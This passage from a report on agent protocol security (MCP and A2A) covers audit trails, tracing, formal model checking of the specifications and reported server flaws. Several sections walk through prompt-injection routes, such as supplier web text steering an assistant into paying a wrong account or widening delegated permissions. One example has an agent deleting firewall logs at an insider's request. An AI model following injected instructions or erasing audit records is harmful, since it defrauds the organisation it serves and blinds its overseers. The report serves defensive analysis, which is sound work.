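| Tool call | $4,800 to that account | The payment server |
| Approval | "Pay this month's bill", with no account number displayed | The assistant's host |

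The problem, shown in the third and fifth rows, is that the account number came from a web page and the employee never saw it. The entries also need a shared identifier so the auditor can match this approval to the right payment among perhaps hundreds that day.

The NSA recommends logging the exact parameters of every tool call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. Two companies could compare fingerprints to confirm that they handled the same text without showing each other the rest of their records. An investigator couldn't recover the text from the fingerprint, so one of the companies would still have to keep a copy.

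An agent that can edit logs can remove evidence from them. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs. The guidance recommends preventing agents from writing to logs and having a person review any request to delete them first. It also acknowledges that agents' logs can be so large and repetitive that important events are hard to find.

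### What the protocols provide for tracing

Software developers already use distributed tracing to follow one request through several programs. Each program passes on an identifier, which a monitoring system uses to link the steps. Model Context Protocol documents three request metadata fields for this information: "traceparent" identifies the whole trace and the step that led to the current call, "tracestate" holds data for particular tracing products, and "baggage" holds other values the sender passes on.

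Some MCP software already used these fields. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), standardizing their names should let products from different suppliers build a single trace from the host to the tool server and any service it calls. MCP's request identifiers can't provide this trace, because a client must use a new identifier when it repeats a call with an employee's answer.

Tracing remains optional. The July revision also marks MCP's built-in logging feature for removal. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs, or, for servers on the user's own machine, ordinary error output. If two companies operate different parts of a chain, they need an agreement about sharing the traces and logs they collect.

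Even a complete trace records only the calls and their order. In the purchasing example, it would show that the assistant fetched a web page before writing to the accounts agent, but not that the account number came from the page. Developers could put the principal's name or an approval number in the baggage field, but the field is unsigned, so any program along the way could change it.

A2A's own identifiers may change at each hop, and its message format has no dedicated field for a trace. Developers can put trace identifiers in the message's metadata or, because A2A runs over web connections, in the standard web header for tracing. The accounts agent must then continue the same trace when it calls its payment tool, or the payment won't appear in the assistant's trace.

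### Mandatory and recommended duties

Technical specifications use "must" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation that developers may ignore for a good reason. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tool servers "must" check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs. Clients "should" show the user the inputs before a call, log tool use and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

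| Duty | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Control access | Mandatory for tool servers | Mandatory for operations on tasks, with no ownership check for conversations |
| Verify the other side's description of itself | Clients must distrust tool hints unless they trust the server | Signing an Agent Card is optional |
| Ask a person before a sensitive action | Recommended | Tasks can pause, but developers decide when |
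| Define what an approval covers | Recommended only as far as showing the tool's inputs | Left to developers |
| Pass on a trace identifier | Optional, with fixed field names | Left to developers |
| Identify the original principal over several hops | Left to developers | Left to developers |

Even some of the mandatory duties are vague. MCP servers must have "proper" access controls, although OAuth authorisation is optional. They must also clean up their outputs, but no program can reliably remove every hidden instruction from ordinary text. An auditor could therefore struggle to tell whether a server complies.

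Protocol designers have good reasons to leave some duties open. A coding assistant usually has a user at the keyboard, while an overnight invoice job may have nobody to ask. A rule that required confirmation for both would stop the overnight job or lead its developers to approve everything automatically. The protocol also cannot verify that a person read a question, because the tool server would receive the same request either way. The 2025 version of the MCP specification, which the NSA quotes, states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

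Companies already have OAuth for permissions, encryption for connections, and gateways and monitoring systems for web traffic. A separate set of security rules for agents would duplicate much of this and could conflict with it.

The argument against leaving duties open is that many developers don't carry them out. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no login, and that many log little or nothing. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a late-April scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. Some of those services may require a login, but all of their operators have to get these choices right.

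Kale, who builds agent systems, argues that MCP's July revision made enforcement harder by moving it from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. Without sessions, every request and every handle needs its own check, but MCP's advice on checking handles is optional.

When agents are combined, a payment can also go through without either agent asking the employee, even if both follow their specifications. The assistant's developers may assume that the accounts agent will ask before it pays, while the accounts agent's developers may assume that any request from the assistant already has approval.

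Deployments vary, which is a strong reason to let companies decide when to ask for approval but a weaker reason to leave the approval format open. One company might require approval for payments above $1,000 and another for those above $10,000, but their software still needs a common way to record what a person approved. MCP takes this approach with its trace fields, which have fixed names but are optional.

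### The dispute over local tool servers

In 2026, security researchers and Anthropic disagreed about who should make MCP's stdio transport safe. Many tool servers run on the same machine as the host. With the stdio transport, the host starts the server as a local process and exchanges messages with it through the process's standard input and output. The command that starts the server usually comes from a configuration file.

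OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that MCP's official software kits make it too easy for untrusted input to reach this command. An outsider who can influence the configuration could choose which program runs. OX Security calls this an architectural flaw that developers inherit when they use the kits. Its researchers report running commands on six live platforms.

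OX Security asked Anthropic to change the kits so that they would start only programs on an approved list or in a declared manifest. It argued that this single change would protect every project that depends on the kits. According to OX Security, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for checking the input.

The MCP project makes a related argument about local servers in its security documentation. The client starts the server itself, and both may have equivalent privileges on the machine. A malicious server can already run code because the user has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server's process. The project therefore doesn't try to protect either one from the other.

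Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* describes similar reasoning from ARMO, another security company. ARMO compares starting a local MCP server with installing a software package, which also runs code the user has chosen to trust.

That comparison works well when a user deliberately installs a server on a personal computer, but less well when a website lets a visitor fill in the server's configuration, because the visitor may have no right to run programs on the website's machine. The website would then be a confused deputy. Anthropic can reasonably hold the website's developers responsible for that mistake, but a safer default would still help if many developers make it with the same kit.

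An approved list wouldn't solve everything. One of the ten products in OX Security's table, Upsonic, already had such a list, and the researchers found a way around it. Also, some legitimate hosts need to start programs that a kit's developers couldn't have known about.

So far, individual projects have made the repairs. OX Security's table, when published, listed LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched, Upsonic as having a warning, and the other six as reported to their developers. The MCP project's summary of its July revision includes no new restriction on the commands a client may start.

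The size of the problem is uncertain. OX Security estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable and cites 150 million downloads of the affected packages, figures that Patch Day Alert treats as estimates. The commands on six live platforms are stronger evidence that the danger is real, but six platforms are too few to show how common it is.

### What public bodies and industry groups advise

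The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is the broadest official advice on these duties. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May as a joint publication of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It divides the work among developers, vendors and operators:

- Developers and vendors should build unified audit logs for all exchanges between agents. They should also prevent agents from delegating work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
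- Vendors and operators should check each request at a central point that applies the organisation's policy. System designers or operators should decide when a person must approve an action, and should never leave that decision to the agent.

The manufacturer could follow this advice if it ran both the assistant and the accounts agent. If another company ran the accounts agent, each company would have its own central policy point, and the companies would have to agree which one decides on a payment. They would also need a shared format for recording delegations.

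The agencies recommend analysing the whole system, since reviewing each part separately can miss failures in how components interact. They suggest STPA for finding unsafe interactions in advance and CAST for investigating incidents. In the purchasing example, this would mean studying the path from the web page to the payment, including the employee's approval.

The NSA's separate guidance on MCP recommends treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review, and inspecting and logging that output between steps. The NSA wrote the guidance in May, before MCP dropped sessions, so its advice on session identifiers is partly out of date, but the advice on outputs still applies.

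*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, classifies threats to MCP systems, with separate categories for failing to distinguish input from instructions and for badly designed trust boundaries and privileges. Reviewers who follow this list would look for problems that a check of logins and access controls could miss.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten list of risks for applications that use agents. Otsuka and colleagues found that the list includes ways to reduce each risk but doesn't define identity protocols or authorisation controls that developers could implement directly. They consider it useful for orientation, as they do NIST's concept paper.

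Otsuka and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. A manufacturer that delegates payments to another company's agent would therefore need a contract that states who must obtain approval, who keeps which records and who bears the loss if money goes to the wrong account.

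## Checking protocol specifications with formal models

Reading the MCP and A2A specifications shows that neither requires an agent to ask the employee before a payment, but it doesn't prove that a sequence of permitted steps leads to an unapproved payment. There are too many sequences to check by hand, so researchers use a program called a model checker to search them. They describe the system as a set of states and permitted steps, and the checker looks for a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks a stated security property.

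In June 2026, Zheng and colleagues presented AgentThread, a framework that applies a model checker to five agent protocols, separately and in combination. A2ABREAK, which Lotfi and colleagues published in September, builds a formal model of A2A alone.

### From written rules to a state model

AgentThread first splits each specification into clauses and records each clause's source, the party it applies to and the strength of its wording (must, should, may or unspecified). Software drafts these records and rejects any whose source text isn't in the document. The MCP specification yielded 37 clauses and A2A's 17.

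Another program turns the records into a model in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change from one state to the next. TLA+ models have this basic form:

Spec = Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

Init describes the starting state, and Next describes the permitted steps. The symbol ∧ means "and", and □ means "always". The subscript stands for the model's variables, and a step may also leave them unchanged.

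An invariant is a condition that must be true in every state the system can reach. Suppose a client opens a session with a tool server, receives a credential and later closes the session. A designer who wants credentials to end with their sessions could write:

session = closed ⇒ credential = revoked

The arrow means "implies". If the specification never requires anyone to revoke the credential, the checker finds this sequence:

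| Step | Session | Credential | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | Holds |
| The client opens a session | Open | Active | Holds, because the session isn't closed |
| The client closes the session | Closed | Active | Fails |

This is a simplified version of a counterexample that AgentThread produced for the November 2025 version of MCP, and it involves no attacker. If closing a session also revoked the credential, the last state would satisfy the invariant and the checker would not report a violation.

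AgentThread uses the TLC checker, which returns the shortest sequence of steps (a counterexample) that breaks an invariant. TLC stops at the first failure, so Zheng and colleagues ran it separately for each invariant. They also divided the models' steps into three kinds. Protocol steps are those the specification allows, environment steps are harmless events such as an expiring token, and adversary steps are things an attacker might do, such as planting an instruction in a tool result. A counterexample therefore shows whether the failure needs an attacker. If a clause in the specification has two reasonable readings, the model includes both.

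### Why the models are small

The number of possible states grows very quickly. Suppose each agent can give every other agent any selection of three permissions. Three agents form six ordered pairs, which makes 18 yes-or-no choices and

2¹⁸ = 262,144

possible arrangements of permissions. With a fourth agent there are 12 pairs, 36 choices and about 69 billion arrangements. Sessions, messages and tools multiply the total further.

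Zheng and colleagues limited each run to 12 operations. Their A2A model has four agents, and their model of MCP joined to A2A has three agents and two sessions. Both have three permissions and eight messages. The counterexamples also apply to larger systems, because a larger system can go through the same short sequence. But an invariant that held within these limits might fail in a longer run or a larger system.

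The *formal verification* documentation page for Moltbot, an agent project that uses TLC, gives the same warning. It adds that the code can drift from the models, so a passing model doesn't guarantee that the software behaves the same way.

A pass also covers only the properties chosen for checking. *μACP* (2026) describes an agent protocol designed for formal checking. TLC checked that resource counters never go below zero and that every message has a fixed-size header and one of four permitted verbs. It explored between one million and ten million states with three to seven agents, including lost and duplicated messages, and found no counterexample. The model left out message contents, so the result provides no evidence about prompt injection.

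### Eleven checks on five protocols

Besides MCP and A2A, AgentThread covers Agent Network Protocol, Agent Communication Protocol and Agent Client Protocol. Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks to each. Some cover general protocol features, such as message format, sessions, identity and credentials. Others address questions specific to agents, such as whether outside content can change an agent's instructions, whether delegation can widen a permission, and whether sensitive actions need consent and leave a record.

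Eleven checks on five protocols make 55 cells:

| Protocol | Findings | Passes | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Network Protocol | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 10 | 10 |

In all five protocols, the checks found problems with consent, audit records, credentials and safe behaviour after an error. Zheng and colleagues consider the most severe problem in any single protocol to be that Agent Client Protocol does not limit where a coding agent can write files. An agent could therefore change security-sensitive files outside its project.

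Not all 35 findings come directly from the model checker. The paper's summary of TLC runs also lists 35 invariants for the individual protocols, but the matching totals are a coincidence. Only 24 of those invariants failed, so the matrix contains 11 more findings than failed invariants. Three of the 11 may be the findings on composition, which Zheng and colleagues checked in separate models. The other eight may depend on missing or weak wording alone. That would be weaker evidence, since Zheng and colleagues note that a missing requirement doesn't show that a system can reach the bad state.

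### Repeating the failures on real software

A counterexample is a sequence of steps in a model, but real software may have a safeguard that the specification doesn't mention. AgentThread therefore translates the steps into calls to a protocol's software development kit, the library developers use to build clients and servers. Where no such call exists, it inspects the source code to confirm that the safeguard is missing.

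Zheng and colleagues report 80 tests: 64 of the five protocols' kits, nine of combinations of protocols and seven of MCP's official reference servers. For MCP and A2A, nine of the ten findings they could test this way appeared in both the specification and the software. The exception was MCP's handling of sessions after an error, where the web transport made up for the gap in the specification.

The paper's tables are inconsistent about the other protocols. The matrix of checks lists 12 findings as confirmed in software, none of them for Agent Network Protocol or Agent Client Protocol. The summary of tests, however, lists two confirmed failures for Agent Network Protocol and six for Agent Client Protocol, which would raise the total to 20. One of those six concerns a check that the matrix marks as not applicable. The MCP and A2A results are the same in both tables, so they are safer to rely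 on.

The assessment of Agent Network Protocol (ANP) also changed between two papers from the same group. In *AgentRFC*, an earlier version of the work from March, Zheng and Zhang (2026) expanded ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", called it the least mature of the five protocols and criticised its message format and its rules for closing sessions. In the June paper, ANP passed the checks on message format and sessions, and Zheng and colleagues described its built-in security mechanisms as the strongest in the study. The later paper may have used better source documents, but the change still shows how much a formal result depends on which text researchers choose and how they read it.

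AgentThread sensibly has labels for counterexamples caused by a mistake in the model or an ambiguous clause. But the published totals don't include the number of counterexamples Zheng and colleagues discarded for these reasons, so readers cannot estimate how often the method produces false alarms.

### Broken rules and missing rules

A finding doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke a rule. Zheng and colleagues sort their findings by the evidence behind them:

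| Type of finding | Evidence in the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conformance | A mandatory rule | MCP servers must clean up tool outputs |
| Recommendation gap | Advice | MCP clients should obtain consent |
| Hardening gap | Nothing, but the researchers think the control should exist | A2A sets no limit on passing permissions along |
| Incomplete layer | A whole area of the protocol is missing or vague | In the March paper, Agent Network Protocol's message format |

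A finding is a protocol violation only if it shows non-conformance with the specification. Software tests confirmed four findings for A2A, on delegation, consent, audit records and credentials. All four are hardening gaps, so A2A's developers could reasonably reply that the specification never guaranteed these controls. Researchers can still argue that it should, but a model checker cannot settle that design question.

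The paper's clearest example of non-conformance involves the MCP specification's requirement to clean up tool outputs. Zheng and colleagues sent five injection messages through the MCP kit, which passed them on unchanged. They describe this as a direct violation of the specification.

But both the November 2025 and current versions of the Model Context Protocol specification place that duty on servers, and the kit isn't a server. A developer could use it to build a compliant server that cleans its own outputs. The November version also recommended, but did not require, that clients validate results before passing them to the model. The kit therefore doesn't breach the specification by itself, but it gives developers no help with a mandatory duty.

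The tests on MCP's reference servers are better evidence, because these programs are servers. The web-fetching server forwarded all five injection patterns, and the servers for databases and for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, each forwarded all three of theirs. Whether this breaks the rule still depends on the word "sanitize", which is vague. A web-fetching server that removed every sentence resembling an instruction would ruin a recipe or a repair manual. If the rule only requires servers to remove malformed data, these servers may comply while still delivering hidden instructions to the model.

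Other parts of the MCP specification are much easier to check. Under the current text, for example, a server's list of tools must not change as a side effect of another request on the same connection. A researcher could turn that rule directly into an invariant, and another researcher would probably write the same one.

### Eight combinations

Zheng and colleagues studied composition by joining pairs of models through a bridge. The bridge has a list of rights, such as adding text to an agent's context, reading a file or delegating a task. It can take only the steps these rights allow, so each counterexample shows which right made the failure possible.

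The researchers then wrote security obligations, which are invariants about what must remain true across the bridge:

| Combination | Obligations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 |
| Two MCP servers in a chain | 7 | 5 |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 |
| Two groups of A2A agents | 4 | 2 |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 |
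| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 30 |

Of the 43 obligations, 30 failed, or about 70%. Thirty-one of the 43 test whether composition opens a particular attack route. The other 12 are controls, which check that the bridge doesn't do something its list of rights rules out, such as creating a login for itself. If all 12 controls held, as one would expect, 30 of the 31 attack routes were open. The 70% failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many controls the researchers included, and it doesn't estimate how many real systems are vulnerable.

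Including the controls was still an improvement, because the later models pass some security obligations. They also passed 40 separate checks that they were well formed. In the March version, Zheng and Zhang found violations of 20 out of 21 invariants in five combined models, so a reader could suspect that those models would fail almost any test.

### The trace from MCP to A2A

In the purchasing example, the assistant is the bridge between MCP and A2A. AgentThread's counterexample for this combination has four stages:

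1. A tool result with an outsider's instruction arrives over MCP, and nobody has cleaned it.
2. The bridge takes the text into its context, and the model marks the bridge as compromised.
3. The bridge delegates work over A2A, and the receiving agent ends up with a permission outside its original grant.
4. Neither protocol's records fully cover the bridge, so no complete trail connects the tool result to the new permission.

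For the manufacturer, this could mean that text from a supplier's page leads to the accounts agent gaining permission to change supplier records, even though its job was only to pay one bill.

Zheng and colleagues say that this failure isn't visible in either protocol alone. The whole path isn't, but their separate checks had already found the missing control on content in MCP and the missing limit on delegation in A2A. If A2A enforced the narrowing rule, the third stage would fail whatever arrived over MCP. But a payment to a false account would still be possible, because the accounts agent's grant could allow it.

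The trace also assumes that the language model can follow the planted instruction. The researchers modelled how content affects the protocols, not how a language model works, so the result gives no probability for the second stage. They also did not repeat the trace on running software. Their software tests of composition covered only chained MCP servers and MCP joined to Agent Client Protocol, so the study did not test a deployed bridge between MCP and A2A.

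### Three recurring failures

The other combinations failed in three ways, whichever protocols the researchers joined:

- Hidden intermediaries: A client may trust a server that forwards its requests to another server, which the client cannot see. Credentials and injected text can then travel further than the client's own checks cover. The same happens when groups of A2A agents delegate tasks to each other.
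- Different meanings of consent and authority: One protocol may require approval for an action that another allows freely. A bridge has to translate between them, and it can drop the approval without producing an error.
- Identity without control of content or scope: Agent Network Protocol can verify the sender of a message cryptographically. That doesn't limit what the message asks for or what permissions the sender passes on.

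The Snyk Labs demonstration motivated these models. Zheng and colleagues studied only pairs of protocols because a third would multiply the number of states and make it harder to tell which step of the bridge caused a failure. But the purchasing example runs from MCP to A2A and back to MCP. A model of only the first crossing could miss a failure that depends on the payment server, such as an approval that the assistant shows to the employee but the payment server never receives.

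### Duties that nobody enforces

For four of the protocols, Zheng and colleagues also recorded which party the specification makes responsible for each control and whether the software kit enforces it. They left out Agent Communication Protocol because it has been archived. Their 35 records contain 32 gaps. In 18 of these (56%), the specification assigns responsibility but the kit has no mechanism for the control. Agent Network Protocol's identity check was the only security control both assigned and enforced. The other enforced controls concerned the structure of messages or sessions.

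The 18 gaps are in the kits, not in servers, so they don't show that 18 controls are missing from deployed systems. If a specification asks a host to obtain consent, the kit's developers may have deliberately left it to the host to show the screen and ask the question. The gaps measure how much work the kits leave to others, some of whom may do it well.

Zheng and colleagues also found that no protocol is responsible for security across a bridge. MCP's isolation rules don't fill this gap, because they limit only what each server can read. The gap also makes failures across a bridge hard to report. When a flaw is in one kit, it's obvious who maintains it, but when a failure involves several components, there may be nobody who can repair the whole path.

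Kale and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* both describe the July revision of MCP as moving security duties to developers and operators. A new count of responsibility gaps might therefore be higher, but researchers would first have to decide which duties a kit should carry out.

### Results for older versions

AgentThread analysed the November 2025 version of MCP and tested version 0.3.25 of the A2A kit, a pre-1.0 release. Some of its results no longer apply directly because current MCP has no sessions. A credential therefore cannot outlast a session, and the counterexample about closing a session would need a new model.

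A new model could similarly check whether one client can use another client's handle. The Model Context Protocol's advice on handles isn't binding, so AgentThread would have to classify a failure as something other than non-conformance.

The rule about sanitizing tool outputs hasn't changed, so the debate about kits and servers also applies to the current version. AgentThread links each invariant to its source text, which should make it easier to find the results that a new version affects. People still have to supply the new documents and adapt the tests.

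### A2ABREAK and the assumption of full compliance

Lotfi and colleagues used a stricter standard for identifying flaws in A2A. They assumed that every party follows all mandatory rules and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard. They counted something as a flaw only if it breaks a security goal stated in the specification and no mandatory, recommended or optional rule prevents it. This avoids one objection to AgentThread, that researchers may be faulting a protocol for lacking controls they would have liked it to have.

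Their method has three stages:

1. Language models extract statements from the A2A specification. One pass looks for definitions and another for rules of behaviour, and a further check compares each statement with the source. This produced 929 statements.
2. The framework builds a state machine, which is a map of the states a task can be in and the transitions between them. Only 283 of the statements described states or transitions. After the framework merged duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions.
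3. A language model searches the map for missing safeguards, such as a sensitive transition without an authorisation check. Another step then tries to refute each candidate, and the researchers review those that survive.

A2ABREAK and AgentThread both use formal models, but in A2ABREAK a language model does most of the searching, and the state machine limits what it can propose. Lotfi and colleagues used model checkers only afterwards, on three of the final findings. In each case the checker found a counterexample with A2A's existing protections and none after the team added its proposed repair. The other eight findings rest on the state machine and human review.

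To test whether the state machine was necessary, Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the specification and asked to find attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, and all nine failed the same refutation step, mostly because existing rules prevented them. This supports using a formal model, but the comparison was uneven because A2ABREAK had five discovery runs. A newer language model might also do better than Opus 4.6 without the state machine.

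One full run of the method cost $40.97 in model fees, and a person could review each finding in about 15 minutes or less. Lotfi and colleagues compare this with earlier work on mobile phone protocols, in which experts spent about 2,800 hours labelling specifications. The method is cheap enough that A2A's developers could repeat it for every new version.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The five runs produced 17 candidates. The automatic refutation step rejected one and accepted 16. The researchers then found that one of the 16 was a duplicate and that existing rules prevented four others, which left 11 confirmed flaws among 15 distinct candidates. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct:

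P = 11 / 15 = 73.3%

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall (R), the share of all real flaws that a method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With P = 73.3%, an F1 of 84.6% is possible only if R = 100%. The count of errors gives the same result:

F1 = (2 × 11) / (2 × 11 + 4 + 0) = 22 / 26 = 84.6%

The 4 is the number of false alarms, and the 0 is the number of missed flaws. Perfect recall here means only that the refutation step did not wrongly reject any of the 17 candidates that A2ABREAK itself proposed. It doesn't show that A2ABREAK found every flaw in A2A, because nobody has a complete list of those flaws and the score leaves out any that A2ABREAK never proposed.

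The precision figure is more informative, because people checked each candidate against the specification. But the three checkers also co-wrote the paper, and the sample is small. If they had misjudged two of the 11, precision would fall to 60%.

PSMBench, a separate benchmark of 14 network protocols with human-checked state machines, gives some idea of how complete A2ABREAK's state machines are. When a language model matched equivalent names, A2ABREAK recovered 104 of the 108 states and 210 of the 297 transitions. It produced 804 transitions in total, and Lotfi and colleagues attribute the extra ones to detailed behaviour that the benchmark's diagrams leave out. Under the benchmark's original matching rule, A2ABREAK found a larger share of the transitions than any of the nine language models compared, but two of them scored higher on transitions once precision was included.

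If the A2A state machine also lacks many of the real transitions, the analysis could have missed some flaws. Extra transitions matter less, because the researchers should be able to rule out an attack that relies on a false transition when they compare it with the specification.

### The maintainers' response and other evidence

Lotfi and colleagues had reported the two most severe of their 11 findings, that conversations have no owner and that identity is lost over several hops. The A2A steering committee's work with them on the specification is a good sign, but it isn't an endorsement of all 11 findings.

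*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how a team at the cloud data company Eon also ran into the missing identity, without a formal model, while running an assistant that uses A2A. It adds that A2A doesn't carry enough provenance for a second person to check an answer. The team would still choose A2A again, which suggests that a missing feature can be serious in one deployment and manageable in another.

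*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a possible repair in a November experiment. Its prototype sends evidence of the original authority along a chain of A2A agents, separately from the login at each hop. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attack conditions, but it did not make authority narrower as agents passed it on, a limit that AgentThread also found missing from the specification. In another test, an approved intermediary with the shared key could change the stated authority and still produce valid evidence, so the evidence cannot prove what the principal originally allowed when every agent holds that key.

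AgentThread and A2ABREAK appear to disagree about identity and capabilities in A2A. A2A passes both checks in AgentThread's matrix, but two of the flaws reported in A2ABREAK concern identity and unverified skills. This is probably because the papers address different questions. AgentThread's capability check covers whether a description is cryptographically tied to the agent that published it, which a signed Agent Card can do, while A2ABREAK examines whether the description is true. Similarly, A2A can identify the immediate caller but not the employee at the start of the chain. A company that reads only the "pass" in AgentThread's matrix could miss both problems.

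Conversely, AgentThread reports that A2A lacks consent and audit rules, but neither gap is among A2ABREAK's 11 flaws. This may be because A2ABREAK only counts flaws that break one of the specification's own security goals.

### An expert threat model

Researchers can also assess a protocol without a formal model. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, published an assessment of MCP, A2A, Agent Network Protocol and Agora in February. Agora is a protocol that lets agents negotiate their own rules of communication through shared documents. The researchers identified 12 risks, four each for setting up a system, running it and updating it. They rated every risk for every protocol, using

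R = L × I

where L is likelihood and I is impact, each on a scale from 1 to 3. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 means medium and 6 or 9 means high.

The ratings come from expert judgement about the protocols' designs, not from records of attacks, and a small difference of opinion can change the result. For a risk of medium likelihood, changing the impact rating from medium to high raises the product from 4 to 6 and the overall risk from medium to high. MCP and Agora generally have higher risk ratings than A2A, while Agent Network Protocol benefits from its cryptographic identities. None of the four protocols is rated low for every risk.

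This approach covers risks that AgentThread and A2ABREAK leave out, such as fake installers, malicious updates and rollbacks to old versions with known flaws, and it can help a company decide which risks to address first. But it doesn't produce a sequence of steps that a developer can replay. For example, it treats A2A's use of OAuth as limiting the damage from stolen tokens, while Lotfi and colleagues traced how identity is lost over several hops even when each login works correctly.

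Anbiaee and colleagues tested one of their MCP risks in software. They connected a client to a legitimate payment server and a malicious one that offered a tool with the same name. A run counted as a failure if the client called the malicious server:

| Rule for choosing a server | Condition | Failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first match | Legitimate server listed first | 0 |
| Use the first match | Malicious server listed first | 100 |
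| Use the best description | Legitimate server has the more convincing text | 0 |
| Use the best description | Malicious server has the more convincing text | 100 |
| Choose at random after a tie | Both descriptions are identical | 52 |

The results follow almost directly from the rules. A client that always takes the first match calls whichever server comes first, and a random choice between two servers is wrong about half the time. The test confirms that the protocol doesn't prevent the mistake, but it doesn't measure how often real hosts make it.

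Under the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, tool names need to be unique only within one server. The specification therefore recommends that a host with several servers tell their tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each tool name. The identifier shouldn't be the name a server gives itself, because another server could use the same one. A host can ignore this advice without breaking a mandatory rule.

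Anbiaee and colleagues also warn of confusion and relay attacks when protocols with different trust models are joined. They call for a shared way to translate identity, capability and provenance between protocols. Lotfi and colleagues leave combining A2A and MCP to future work, so AgentThread is the only one of the three studies that traces failures across that connection. Its results suggest that the translation would also have to cover consent, since a bridge can preserve the sender's identity and still lose the approval that an action required.

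## Cases reported in real systems

A model checker finds failures that a specification allows, even if they have never occurred in practice. Published cases come from real software, but they vary in strength as evidence. Some are attacks with real victims, others are demonstrations that researchers staged, like the Snyk Labs test, and many are flaws that a vendor fixed before any known attack.

### Unchecked requests in five tool servers

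In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin wrote that five organisations had fixed the same kind of flaw in their tool servers after he reported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia.

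The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a server accepts a web address from outside and opens it without checking where it leads. Suppose the manufacturer's web-reading server runs inside the company network. Text on a supplier's page might lead the assistant to request an internal address. The server would then act as a confused deputy, using its own network access to fetch a page that outsiders can't reach.

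Google's flaw, in MCP Toolbox for Databases versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, is the best documented of the five. According to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-14540 in the public catalogue of software flaws, the toolbox cleaned up the parameters it received, but the component making web requests followed redirects without restriction and never checked the destination address. A request that looked acceptable could therefore be redirected to another address, inside or outside the network. The entry lists both an attacker and a malicious prompt in the data as possible causes.

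Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 (high), a score that reflects the lack of any reported exploit. On 31 July, the US agency CISA added an assessment to the entry, listing exploitation as "none" but judging that an attacker could automate it. Google's fix checks addresses against lists of allowed and blocked ranges. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server connects.

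JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an approved list, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project, which did not fetch addresses supplied by callers. Mohiuddin rates the flaw as medium severity and says the bank confirmed it and deployed a fix.

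Weaviate's fix restricts one module's settings to Google's own addresses. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, had fetched addresses that came from the platform's data suppliers. Mohiuddin also says five US federal tool servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings in early October.

These flaws are not always easy to repair. Another open-data tool server, unrelated to DINUM's, received a fix that filtered out numerical internet addresses. GitLab's July advisory, *CVE-2026-53509* (2026), reports a way around the filter.

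*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft from June, recommends that a server check the address at the moment it connects, not when it first reads the request, and repeat the check after every redirect. It also recommends that the operating system or container limit which addresses the server can reach, so that a mistake in the server's check doesn't expose the whole network. This limit is probably the most useful measure for the manufacturer, because it works even for a tool server whose code nobody in the company has read.

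### The dispute over "protocol pivoting"

Mohiuddin presents the five fixes as support for an argument he made in May, that the problem is structural. If so, he predicted, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. Related work in the same month used the name "protocol pivoting" for something broader. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint dated 24 May, defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and ends with abilities that only another protocol provides. The preprint calls this a new attack class and describes three forms:

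- An attacker starts in MCP and gains privileges over A2A, because the receiving agent trusts the sender.
- A malicious agent impersonates another over A2A and so adds capabilities on the MCP side.
- Text that arrives over one protocol influences what an agent does over another.

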